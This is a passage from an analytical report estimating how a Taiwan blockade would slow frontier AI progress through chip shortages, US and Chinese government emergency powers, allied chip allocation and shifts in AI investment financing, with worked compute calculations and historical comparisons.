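The evidence on how much compute matters inside a lab is disputed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI had sped up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. He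 argues that the share falls below half once the estimate accounts for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to supply its faster researchers. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If METR is right, AI systems might one day improve algorithms so quickly that progress would speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion. A blockade that began after that point would slow AI progress much less than one that began now.

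### A worked example in effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If physical compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, effective compute grows about 20-fold. Progress is easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

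log₁₀ 3.3 + log₁₀ 6 = 0.52 + 0.78 = 1.30.

Effective compute normally grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms provide 60 percent of that growth. With a tenth of the planned chips, physical compute grows only 1.23-fold, or 0.09 orders of magnitude. The size of the slowdown then depends on how fast algorithms keep improving.

| Algorithmic progress during the blockade | Growth in effective compute over the year | Fall in the pace of progress | Delay after one year |
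|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 7.4-fold | 33% | 4 months |
| Logarithmic growth halves | 3-fold | 63% | 8 months |
| Slows in proportion to compute growth | 1.7-fold | 83% | 10 months |

Halving the logarithmic growth means algorithms become about 2.4 times as efficient in a year instead of six times. It is a coincidence that the resulting slowdown and the shortfall in compute are both 63 percent. The last row applies Whitfill and colleagues' long-run result to a single year. This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers would still have all their old chips for experiments.

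The result also depends heavily on the estimate that algorithms normally become six times as efficient each year. If they became only twice as efficient, the same chip shortage would slow progress by 52 percent, even if it didn't affect algorithmic progress. If they became fifty times as efficient, the shortage would slow progress by only 19 percent.

All of these slowdowns are several times larger than Bloomberg's 5.3 percent GDP loss, but the GDP figure measures a shortfall in the level of output, while the AI figures measure how much less progress developers would make during the year.

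### Why the world's chips are a rough guide to research compute

The example assumes that research compute at frontier labs grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents are about a tenth of the world total, which the AI Index estimates at 17.1 million.

Labs' compute could therefore grow faster than the world's stock if they took a larger share of it. If they doubled their share during the blockade, their compute would grow almost 2.5-fold while the world's stock grew only 1.23-fold. With algorithmic progress unaffected, the pace of AI progress would then fall by about 10 percent instead of 33 percent. But cloud companies and other users would have strong reasons to keep their chips.

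Labs may also have more growth to lose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth fell to 1.23-fold a year, the pace would drop by 41 percent.

### How the delay builds up

In the first few months, a blockade might hurt AI developers less than most of the economy. They could keep using their installed chips, and the models they released would mostly come from research and training that began before the crisis.

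Suppose again that deliveries continue as planned for two months and then fall to a tenth. If algorithmic progress is unaffected, the shortfall and the delay grow as follows.

| Time since the blockade began | Shortfall in compute | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 9% | 11 days |
| 6 months | 30% | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 57% | 3.4 months |
| 2 years | 80% | 6.5 months |

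By the third month, the percentage shortfall in compute is larger than Bloomberg's estimate of the average GDP loss for the year. But an eleven-day delay would be hard to notice, while the damage to trade and industry would already be obvious.

Slower algorithmic progress would add to the delay gradually. Suppose experimental compute stops growing, and twice as many experiments would normally produce discoveries twice as fast. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, algorithms would then improve at about 66 percent of their normal logarithmic rate in the first year and 36 percent in the second. Together with the chip shortage in the table, this would put developers about six months behind after one year and thirteen or fourteen months behind after two.

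The delay could also cause further delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that more capable models make research more productive, so a lab that gets its next model late must do its research with a weaker model for longer. Car plants and ports might return to normal within months of the blockade ending, but AI developers would still lack the chips that TSMC had not made during it.

### Existing forecasts of a war's effect on AI

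Few forecasters have written about how a war would change AI timelines, the dates by which they expect AI to reach particular levels of capability. The most direct discussion is a LessWrong post. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters usually imagine a war over Taiwan as a consequence of the AI race, but that China might well attack for other reasons before very powerful AI exists. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37 percent.

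The author expects that a war would "almost certainly" slow AI by disrupting access to compute, but doesn't estimate by how much. The post links to two very different chip forecasts. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The author calls these thoughts mostly speculation and asks people with more expertise to model the effect properly.

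Traders on a play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, bet on whether military research spending would speed up AI more than the loss of chips would slow it. The market price implied an 18 percent chance that a war would shorten timelines, but only about 15 people seem to have traded on it.

Even a busier market of this kind would reveal little about the size of the effect, because traders bet only on its direction. It would also be hard to settle. The market's creator plans to use forecasts on another site, Metaculus, of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but those could move during a war for unrelated reasons. As one commenter points out, nobody could observe how AI would have developed without the war.

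## How governments could protect or divert AI resources

The estimates of delay so far mostly assume that buyers compete for the remaining chips. In a war, governments would largely decide who gets them. A government could reserve the chips for AI labs, which would shorten the delay, or take the labs' chips and staff for the military, which would lengthen it. GDP might be much the same either way.

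### The Defense Production Act

The main American tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law passed at the start of the Korean War that lets the president direct private companies for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I covers priority orders and the allocation of scarce goods, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers.

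A priority-rated order puts a buyer ahead of other customers. If the Pentagon orders servers for intelligence analysis and puts a rating on the contract, the server maker has to fill that order before any unrated or lower-rated work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The server maker then puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, so Nvidia must supply the accelerators for those servers before it serves commercial customers. Nvidia and the other companies in the supply chain are still paid, but commercial customers get their accelerators later.

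Officials could also give a lab's orders a priority rating, though they would first have to classify its work as a defense program. A rating has no force abroad, so it would bind TSMC's plant in Arizona but not the company's plants in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea.

Allocation goes further by letting officials decide who gets a material, service or facility and how much. Under Commerce Department rules, they can require a company to reserve capacity, order it to take or stop a particular action, or cap how much of a material goes to one use. Before controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship. Accelerators would easily meet that test in a full blockade.

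The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). But presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, according to research he cites by the former military appeals judge James Baker, so its limits are uncertain.

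In a severe chip shortage, governments would probably have to allocate chips in fixed quantities, because priority orders work badly when there are too many of them. Early in the Second World War, American officials issued so many high priority ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery. In 1943 they switched to giving each war agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminum.

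Under Title III, the government can lend to a company, guarantee its loans, subsidize it or promise to buy what it makes. That could pay for a packaging plant or a power supply, but neither would be ready in the first year of a blockade. The law also limits the unspent money its fund can carry over to $750 million, about a week of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. Congress can appropriate far more, and the Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027. The Congressional Research Service highlights chemicals, strategic materials and munitions in that request.

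The US government would find it harder to redirect engineers than chips. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, so the president can't use it to order a researcher to change jobs. Title VII provides for a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service. The government could also hire people away, order their employer to do particular work, or ask Congress to bring back the draft.

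The DPA once let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A separate military procurement law still allows the president to place compulsory orders when war has begun or is imminent, and to take over plants that refuse them. In a war or emergency, the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary both order power plants to run and direct where their electricity goes.

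| Tool | How it could help AI labs | How it could hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-rated orders | Labs receive new chips first | The military receives new chips and rented compute first |
| Allocation | Officials reserve chips, packaging or cloud capacity for labs | Officials cap what labs can buy or use |
| Loans, purchases and subsidies | Public money builds packaging plants and power supplies | Public money builds weapons plants that hire the same engineers |
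| Emergency electricity orders | Data centers keep their power | Other users get the power |

Electricity would probably matter less than chips. A lab that receives a tenth of its planned accelerators needs little additional power.

The powers to issue priority orders, allocate goods and make loans or purchases expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, gives this date. The president signed the bill in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress let the powers lapse for several weeks in late 2025, but it would almost certainly renew them in a war with China.

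Congress might narrow the president's powers under Title I of the Defense Production Act. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, a condition that a war over Taiwan would meet. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June could matter more in a long blockade, because it would limit the president's control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

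### Threats and uses in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give the military unrestricted access to its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if the company refused, Hegseth threatened to either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut ties with it, or use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor Claude to the military's needs.

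Two days later, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) confirmed both threats and called them contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. The Pentagon carried out the first threat, and Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation arrived by letter on March 4 and covered only customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

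Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal grounds to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Neither case settled what the Defense Production Act allows.

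Rozenshtein's analysis suggests that the government has a strong case if it wants earlier access to a product a company already sells, and a weaker one if it wants a new product, such as a version of Claude retrained without its safeguards. The default rules let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. So officials could probably take a large part of a lab's computing capacity to run existing models, but might struggle in court to make its researchers build a new military model. A company might still agree to build one to avoid a long legal fight.

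Chipmakers could also face orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the DPA as leverage to get Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Pentagon denied the discussions took place, according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. One unnamed official said the government could use the law to make Nvidia devote more of its output to military work. The official was describing a way to punish the company, but such an order would also leave fewer chips for AI labs.

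In 2026, the US government used the Defense Production Act mostly for weapons and energy. President Trump invoked it in June to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Some of the act's funding went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

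### If Washington puts frontier AI first

Many American officials already talk about AI as a contest that neither side can let the other win. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that neither country can risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to protect its AI labs during a war.

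During a full blockade, a government would have few new chips to give frontier labs. Suppose that the labs normally own or rent 40 percent of the world's accelerators and receive 40 percent of the new ones, and that the blockade cuts the supply of new chips to a tenth of its usual level. If the government gave the labs every new chip, they would get a quarter of their normal deliveries instead of a tenth. If the stock of chips would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, as assumed earlier, the labs would end the year with 52 percent less compute than planned instead of 63 percent less.

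Redirecting existing chips would help more. If the government also made other owners rent half of their accelerators to the labs, the shortfall would shrink to about 30 percent. The DPA covers services and facilities as well as materials, so it might permit such an order, though companies would surely challenge it. Banks, retailers and software companies would lose AI services they relied on, so GDP might fall slightly further while frontier research sped up.

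### If the military needs come first

It is at least as easy to imagine governments diverting AI resources as protecting them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that American munitions stocks are too small and that the defense industry has too little capacity. The bill includes $47.2 billion for more munitions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. A war with China would make both problems worse.

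Making missiles and radios wouldn't necessarily take many chips from AI labs. Most weapons use older processors, and few need the stacked memory and CoWoS packaging that limit the supply of accelerators. Weapons makers would compete for chips much more with carmakers, which also use older ones, than with AI labs. But they would compete with AI labs for some engineers, for advanced programmable chips and for space on TSMC's Arizona production lines.

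The military's own use of AI is a greater threat to frontier research. The armed forces already use Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation, and in a war they would want to run such models far more often. In the example lab from Dean and Larsen's proposal, 64 percent of compute goes to making models more capable and 21 percent to serving customers. If military orders took 20 percent of the lab's compute, it could keep all its research compute by dropping most of its customers. If they took 40 percent, it would have to cut its research compute by 30 percent even after dropping every customer.

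GDP would hardly change if a government diverted chips from training better AI models to sorting satellite images. National accountants value government services and in-house research largely at cost, so an hour of chip time adds about as much to GDP in either use.

Military work might still improve general models. Researchers could learn to use compute more efficiently by writing drone software that has to run on a small chip, and analysts would find weaknesses in today's models. But narrow systems for targeting or logistics would probably contribute less to frontier AI than the general research they displaced.

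### China's tools and incentives

China's government has broader formal powers than the US government, and courts are less likely to restrain it. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state, once it declares a mobilization, to requisition civilian property, with compensation afterward, and to take control of sectors such as energy and information networks. The law also requires most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense service if called. Chinese officials could therefore transfer data centers and engineers to the armed forces, or from smaller AI companies to a favored lab, more directly than American officials could.

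How governments would use those powers is uncertain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that China's leaders share Silicon Valley's belief that human-level AI is close. They describe a Chinese strategy that favors practical uses such as robotics, and say the country's armed forces are building AI into autonomous systems, planning and battlefield simulations. A wartime government with that outlook might use its scarce chips to run existing models and postpone frontier training.

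A government that expected a breakthrough would have the opposite incentive. Chinese labs have capable researchers but too few chips, and by 2025 a shortage of compute had already forced DeepSeek to delay a model. A blockade would cut American labs off from most of their new chips while Huawei kept producing. If Beijing gave Huawei's output to its best labs, they could narrow the gap even if their own progress didn't speed up.

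Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this as a possible reason for China to act before American factories can replace Taiwan's, which they don't expect to happen before 2030. They still think politics would matter far more than AI in any decision to attack. Someone less cautious would see frontier AI as a cause of a war that would also damage it.

### Who gets the chips among allies

Taiwan might be able to export some chips in a partial blockade, and friendly countries would have to divide them. In the European exercise that Leonard reported in June 2026, the delegates representing Taipei and Washington claimed all the chips for the United States because Taiwan relies entirely on US military support.

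The effect on AI would depend heavily on that decision. Suppose the supply of accelerators halves and the United States would normally have received 72 percent of it, in line with its share of AI compute since 2022.

| How allies divide the accelerators | Share of normal US deliveries | US compute after one year | Compute elsewhere after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same cut | 50% | 35% below plan | 35% below plan |
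| The United States takes them all | 69% | 21% below plan | 70% below plan |

The delay in American compute would fall from about four months to a little over two. If the same rule applied to chips for cars and machinery, European factories would lose far more output. A single decision could therefore deepen Europe's GDP loss and speed up frontier AI, since most leading labs are American.

An exercise is weak evidence of what governments would do. Leonard's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the meetings, and the delegates were stating a bargaining position. Their argument also assumes that the United States would defend Taiwan, which President Trump has put in doubt. Other allies also have leverage they could use to demand accelerators. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

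The European Union would struggle to use that leverage quickly. Cyprus routinely vetoes discussion of Taiwan, so officials sometimes meet in smaller groups of member states. People involved told Leonard that Europe might have only hours to respond. The EU's 2023 Chips Act allows priority orders at some European chip plants in a crisis, but those plants don't make the logic dies for leading accelerators.

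### What the Second World War shows

American output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half between 1941 and 1944. Yet the government halted civilian car production in February 1942 and rationed gasoline, tires and many foods. Almost no new family cars were made after the halt, though a forecast based on GDP would have predicted a boom.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992) that the boom was partly an artifact of how statisticians measured output. Weapons made up much of the extra output, and statisticians valued them at prices the government had set or negotiated rather than market prices. Price controls also hid inflation, because shops sold worse goods at the official price or ran out. After correcting for this hidden inflation, Higgs found that real consumption per person fell after 1941 and hadn't recovered by 1945.

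GDP was a poor guide to how any particular industry fared during the war, because the government had decided which industries would grow. Weapons may have been worth a great deal to Americans, who wanted to win, but that bears only on whether the country was better off.

Some of the fields favored during the war gained for decades. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency, paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions from its contracts and found that places that received more of this research in a given technology produced more patents in it until at least the 1970s. Those places also gained more high-technology businesses and jobs. Public contracts for AI labs could have similar long-run benefits, even if the work began with narrow military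 aims.

But those contracts bought scientists' time, laboratories and electronic parts, which the United States already had or could soon make. The country also entered the war with millions of unemployed workers, its own oil and steel, and car plants that it could convert to make tanks and aircraft, whereas it can't convert car plants to make AI accelerators.

Rubber is a closer comparison. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply. The government rationed tires, and it rationed gasoline so that people would drive less and wear out fewer tires. It also financed a synthetic rubber industry that was meeting most of the country's needs within about three years. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the raw materials were available at home. A new chip factory can take more than three years to build and needs specialized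 machines from several countries.

Extra money therefore couldn't expand AI labs' supply of chips during a blockade the way it expanded American industry in the 1940s. If Washington gave one lab $10 billion to buy accelerators, the lab could outbid its rivals, but the world would have hardly any more accelerators that year. The money would do more good if it were spent on research into better algorithms, or on rent for chips that a lab already used but could no longer afford.

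## How investors could deepen or soften the effect on AI

Private money pays for nearly all AI data centers, and in a Taiwan crisis investors might withdraw it before chip deliveries were disrupted. A blockade would make the lost money matter less, because there would be few chips to buy. It would also let the owners of existing chips charge more for them.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the money passes through a few cloud companies, which build data centers to use themselves and to rent out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, though some of that is for things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh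 2026) projects a total of more than $800 billion once Oracle is included, which would exceed the five companies' combined cash from operations for the first time.

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for data centers out of earnings. The first four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. *The economics of the AI boom* estimates that internal cash now covers about 60 percent of the buildout, down from nearly all of it three years earlier.

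Debt covers much of the rest, and some of it stays off the companies' balance sheets. To build its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. According to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, a separate financing vehicle raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity. The vehicle owes the debt, and Meta will start paying rent in 2029.

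The project has so little equity that a 10 percent fall in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reports that the project's income should be about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a 13 percent drop in income would leave it just able to pay. The same article puts the debt in structures of this kind at about $1.4 trillion, with banks holding roughly half. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" and warns that a shock could spread when the vehicles have to refinance or when lenders call on guarantees.

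AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, profitable business to draw on, so they also sell shares. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026, enough on its own to cover about nine months of compute and infrastructure spending at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic also has revenue to spend. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April.

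### What would dry up first

In a panic, sales of new shares would probably stop first. Investors have no obligation to buy, and a lab's existing owners would rather wait than sell part of the company at half its earlier price. New loans to the separate companies set up to finance data centers would probably stop soon afterward. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, could still sell bonds, but at a higher interest rate. Their earnings would be the longest-lasting source of funding, though a deep recession would reduce those too.

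The labs have some protection because several of their suppliers are also their investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia own stakes in OpenAI. A cloud company that didn't want to lose a large customer could accept shares instead of cash for computing time.

Existing contracts would also sustain spending for a while. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Its suppliers can count on some of that money in a downturn, but the commitments would make it hard for Alphabet to save cash by ordering less.

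### Why a market shock could arrive before the chip shortage

Researchers at CSIS ran exercises in which hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies described how they would respond to crises over Taiwan. One scenario was a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet. Hedge funds expected to start selling their Chinese and Taiwanese holdings within hours. Investors might sell even if they thought diplomats would settle the matter, because they feared being the last to sell.

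Investors could pull out long before chips ran short. Chip deliveries could continue for up to two months into a blockade, and a collision between two jets wouldn't stop them at all. A lab in the middle of raising money could therefore lose its investors while its chips were still arriving on schedule.

CSIS held the exercises before Taiwan's election in January 2024, when the AI boom was young, and the participants talked mostly about Chinese assets, so their answers are weak evidence of how quickly they would sell Nvidia shares today. Investors now have much more to lose. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*).

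Not every scare causes a panic. Markets hardly reacted to China's large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, because investors had expected something like them. The CSIS participants also thought financial distress would substantially harm the real economy only if the crisis dragged on. A two-week panic might delay a lab's fundraising but not its research.

### How much AI investment adds to American growth

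Bloomberg's GDP estimates include a jump in market volatility but not a slump in AI investment. Adding that slump might change the estimates less than the size of the AI investment boom suggests.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. Some analysts attribute most of the recent growth to AI. The investment firm Apollo calculates in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* that AI investment contributed 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2 points of growth over three quarters. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centers.

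Apollo's figure counts investment without subtracting imports. When an American company imports a server, statisticians add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips offset roughly all of the contribution from investment in computers and software.

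Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how the economy would look without the AI boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and he assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports. By his estimate, the buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3 percent. The rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brought the total to 0.6 percent. If the buildout and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

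Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027 shows the same gap between spending and growth. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), the bank expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from an annual rate of more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later, or nearly 4 percent of the US economy. Yet it expects AI investment to add only 0.2 points to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.6 points if the bank counts chips that official investment statistics miss.

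AI investment could therefore collapse while American GDP fell by less than 1 percent, compared with the 6.6 percent loss that Bloomberg estimates for a war. The damage could be worse if the collapse also caused defaults. Furman stresses that he used only one model, and the Fed's model isn't designed to trace losses from a vehicle that finances data centers to the banks and private funds that lent to it.

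### When chips are scarcer than money

In a full blockade, AI companies would run out of chips to buy long before they ran out of money. Suppose they had planned to spend $100 billion on accelerators and only a tenth of the chips arrived. At the old prices, those would cost $10 billion. Investors could withdraw $90 billion before the companies had to buy fewer chips, or $70 billion if the price tripled.

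The harm from a financial shock can't just be added to the harm from a chip shortage. A panic would do the most additional harm in a crisis that frightened investors without stopping Taiwan's exports, because money, rather than supply, would then limit how many chips AI companies could buy.

Scarcity would also help anyone who already owned accelerators. Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips come out, but CNAS found that renting Nvidia's H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The rental price of the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5 in March, according to a price index that CNAS cites. Both prices rose while Taiwan's factories were running at full capacity.

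A company that owned 100,000 B200s and rented them out 80 percent of the time at $5 an hour each would earn about $3.5 billion a year. If a blockade doubled the market price, the company could in principle earn another $3.5 billion. But if customers had already reserved three-quarters of the chips at fixed prices, it would earn only about $900 million more.

Old chips might also become better collateral. Faster GPUs replace existing ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, as Chicago Booth points out. A blockade would interrupt that replacement. The value of a chip to a lender is roughly

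V = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + …,

where Rₜ is the rent the chip earns in year t and r is the return the lender demands.

Suppose a chip has four years left, its rent normally falls by 30 percent a year, and lenders demand an annual return of 8 percent. The chip is worth 2.17 times its first year's rent. If a blockade kept the rent level for two years before it began to fall, the chip would be worth 2.70 times that rent, about a quarter more. But if panic also made lenders demand 20 percent, the value would fall back to 2.17 times the rent. Owners would gain only if rents rose sharply or lenders stayed fairly calm.

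Owners of unfinished data centers would do much worse, because their buildings would open with few chips. A tenant as financially strong as Meta could keep paying rent on a half-empty building, but a young company might not. Two data center loans that looked equally safe before the crisis could therefore carry very different risks of default.

Labs that rent their computing power would also suffer from higher prices. CNAS expects well-funded AI companies to absorb the extra cost of scarce chips, while academic researchers risk being unable to afford them. In a war, a lab that couldn't raise money might be unable to afford them either, but a richer company would rent the chips it gave up. A panic could therefore shift frontier research toward companies such as Google and Meta, which earn a lot from advertising, without reducing the world's computing power. Progress might still slow if research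 teams broke up or the richer companies used the chips to serve customers.

Dollar figures for AI investment could hide the shortage, because buyers would pay more for each chip. This was already happening on a small scale in the third quarter of 2026. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that computer prices, which usually fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent that quarter.

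### Where the unspent money could go

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If nine-tenths of that equipment were unavailable, about 60 percent of the budget would go unspent. Companies might use the money to repay debt or keep it as a reserve. Some might invest it in power supplies, which CNAS describes as the most common constraint on AI growth in 2024 and 2025, so that they could use new chips as soon as they arrived. Others might hire researchers to get more out of the chips they had.

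They could also pay for factories outside Taiwan. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, so a tenth of the five cloud companies' capital spending would exceed that. Stratechery argues that these companies should already be helping Samsung or Intel compete with TSMC, because the chip shortage is costing them revenue. A war would give them a far stronger reason to do so, but new capacity would still take years to build.

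A panic could instead reduce investment in factories. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS blames that caution for much of the 2026 shortage. If a war scare made these companies cautious again, AI developers might not run short of chips until two or three years later, when GDP could already have recovered.

### Three earlier shocks

The pandemic, the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2026 war with Iran show how AI spending has responded to trouble elsewhere in the economy.

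| Shock | American GDP | AI and chip investment | Taiwan's chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, 2020 | Fell about 2% | Five cloud companies' capital spending rose by more than a third | Stayed open |
| Fall in technology shares, 2022 | Grew about 2.5% | Cloud spending rose by about a fifth, then slipped in 2023; TSMC's investment fell in 2023 and 2024 | Stayed open, with spare capacity by 2023 |
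| Iran war, 2026 | Grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third | Four cloud companies raised their spending plans by about $90 billion | Stayed open, at full capacity |

In 2020, world output fell by about 3 percent, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3 percent. The loss against the forecast was around 6 percent, slightly more than Bloomberg estimates for a blockade. Yet capital spending at the five cloud companies rose from roughly $70 billion to $97 billion, though Amazon's warehouses accounted for much of the increase. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in its financial year, helped by an acquisition, and OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model. Lockdowns had increased demand for online services, and central banks had made borrowing cheap. After a blockade, demand for computing power might stay just as strong, but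 Taiwan couldn't supply the chips to meet it.

Carmakers canceled chip orders that year because they expected a long slump, and chipmakers gave their place to other customers. When car sales recovered, the carmakers couldn't get enough chips, which cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. An AI company that canceled orders in the first weeks of a Taiwan crisis could lose its place too.

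GDP does not always reflect falls in technology stocks or in cloud companies' capital spending. In 2022, American GDP grew while rising interest rates pushed the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down by a third. Cloud companies cut back about a year later. Their capital spending rose to roughly $160 billion in 2022 and fell slightly in 2023, with Meta making some of the deepest cuts.

Frontier labs got through the 2022 fall in tech shares easily, partly because they needed much less money than they do now. In January 2023, shortly after the Nasdaq's low point, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI over several years. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. In 2022 the cloud companies could also pay for their data centers from earnings, so a similar fall in share prices would probably hurt AI more today.

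The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas, and Chatham House noted that by April 2026 the IMF was warning of a possible global recession. But AI spending kept growing. The four largest cloud companies raised their planned spending for the year from a little over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion by October. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that American investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent that quarter. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) shows that analysts more than doubled their forecast of the five companies' 2027 capital spending over the twelve months to October, from $495 billion to $1.13 trillion.

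AI companies spend much less on energy than on chips, and the United States produces most of its own oil and gas. The Iran war is also the only one of the three shocks to hit the AI industry when it relied heavily on borrowed money. Lenders kept financing data centers, but the closure of Hormuz never threatened to leave those data centers without chips.

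## Comparing scenarios by GDP loss and by effect on AI

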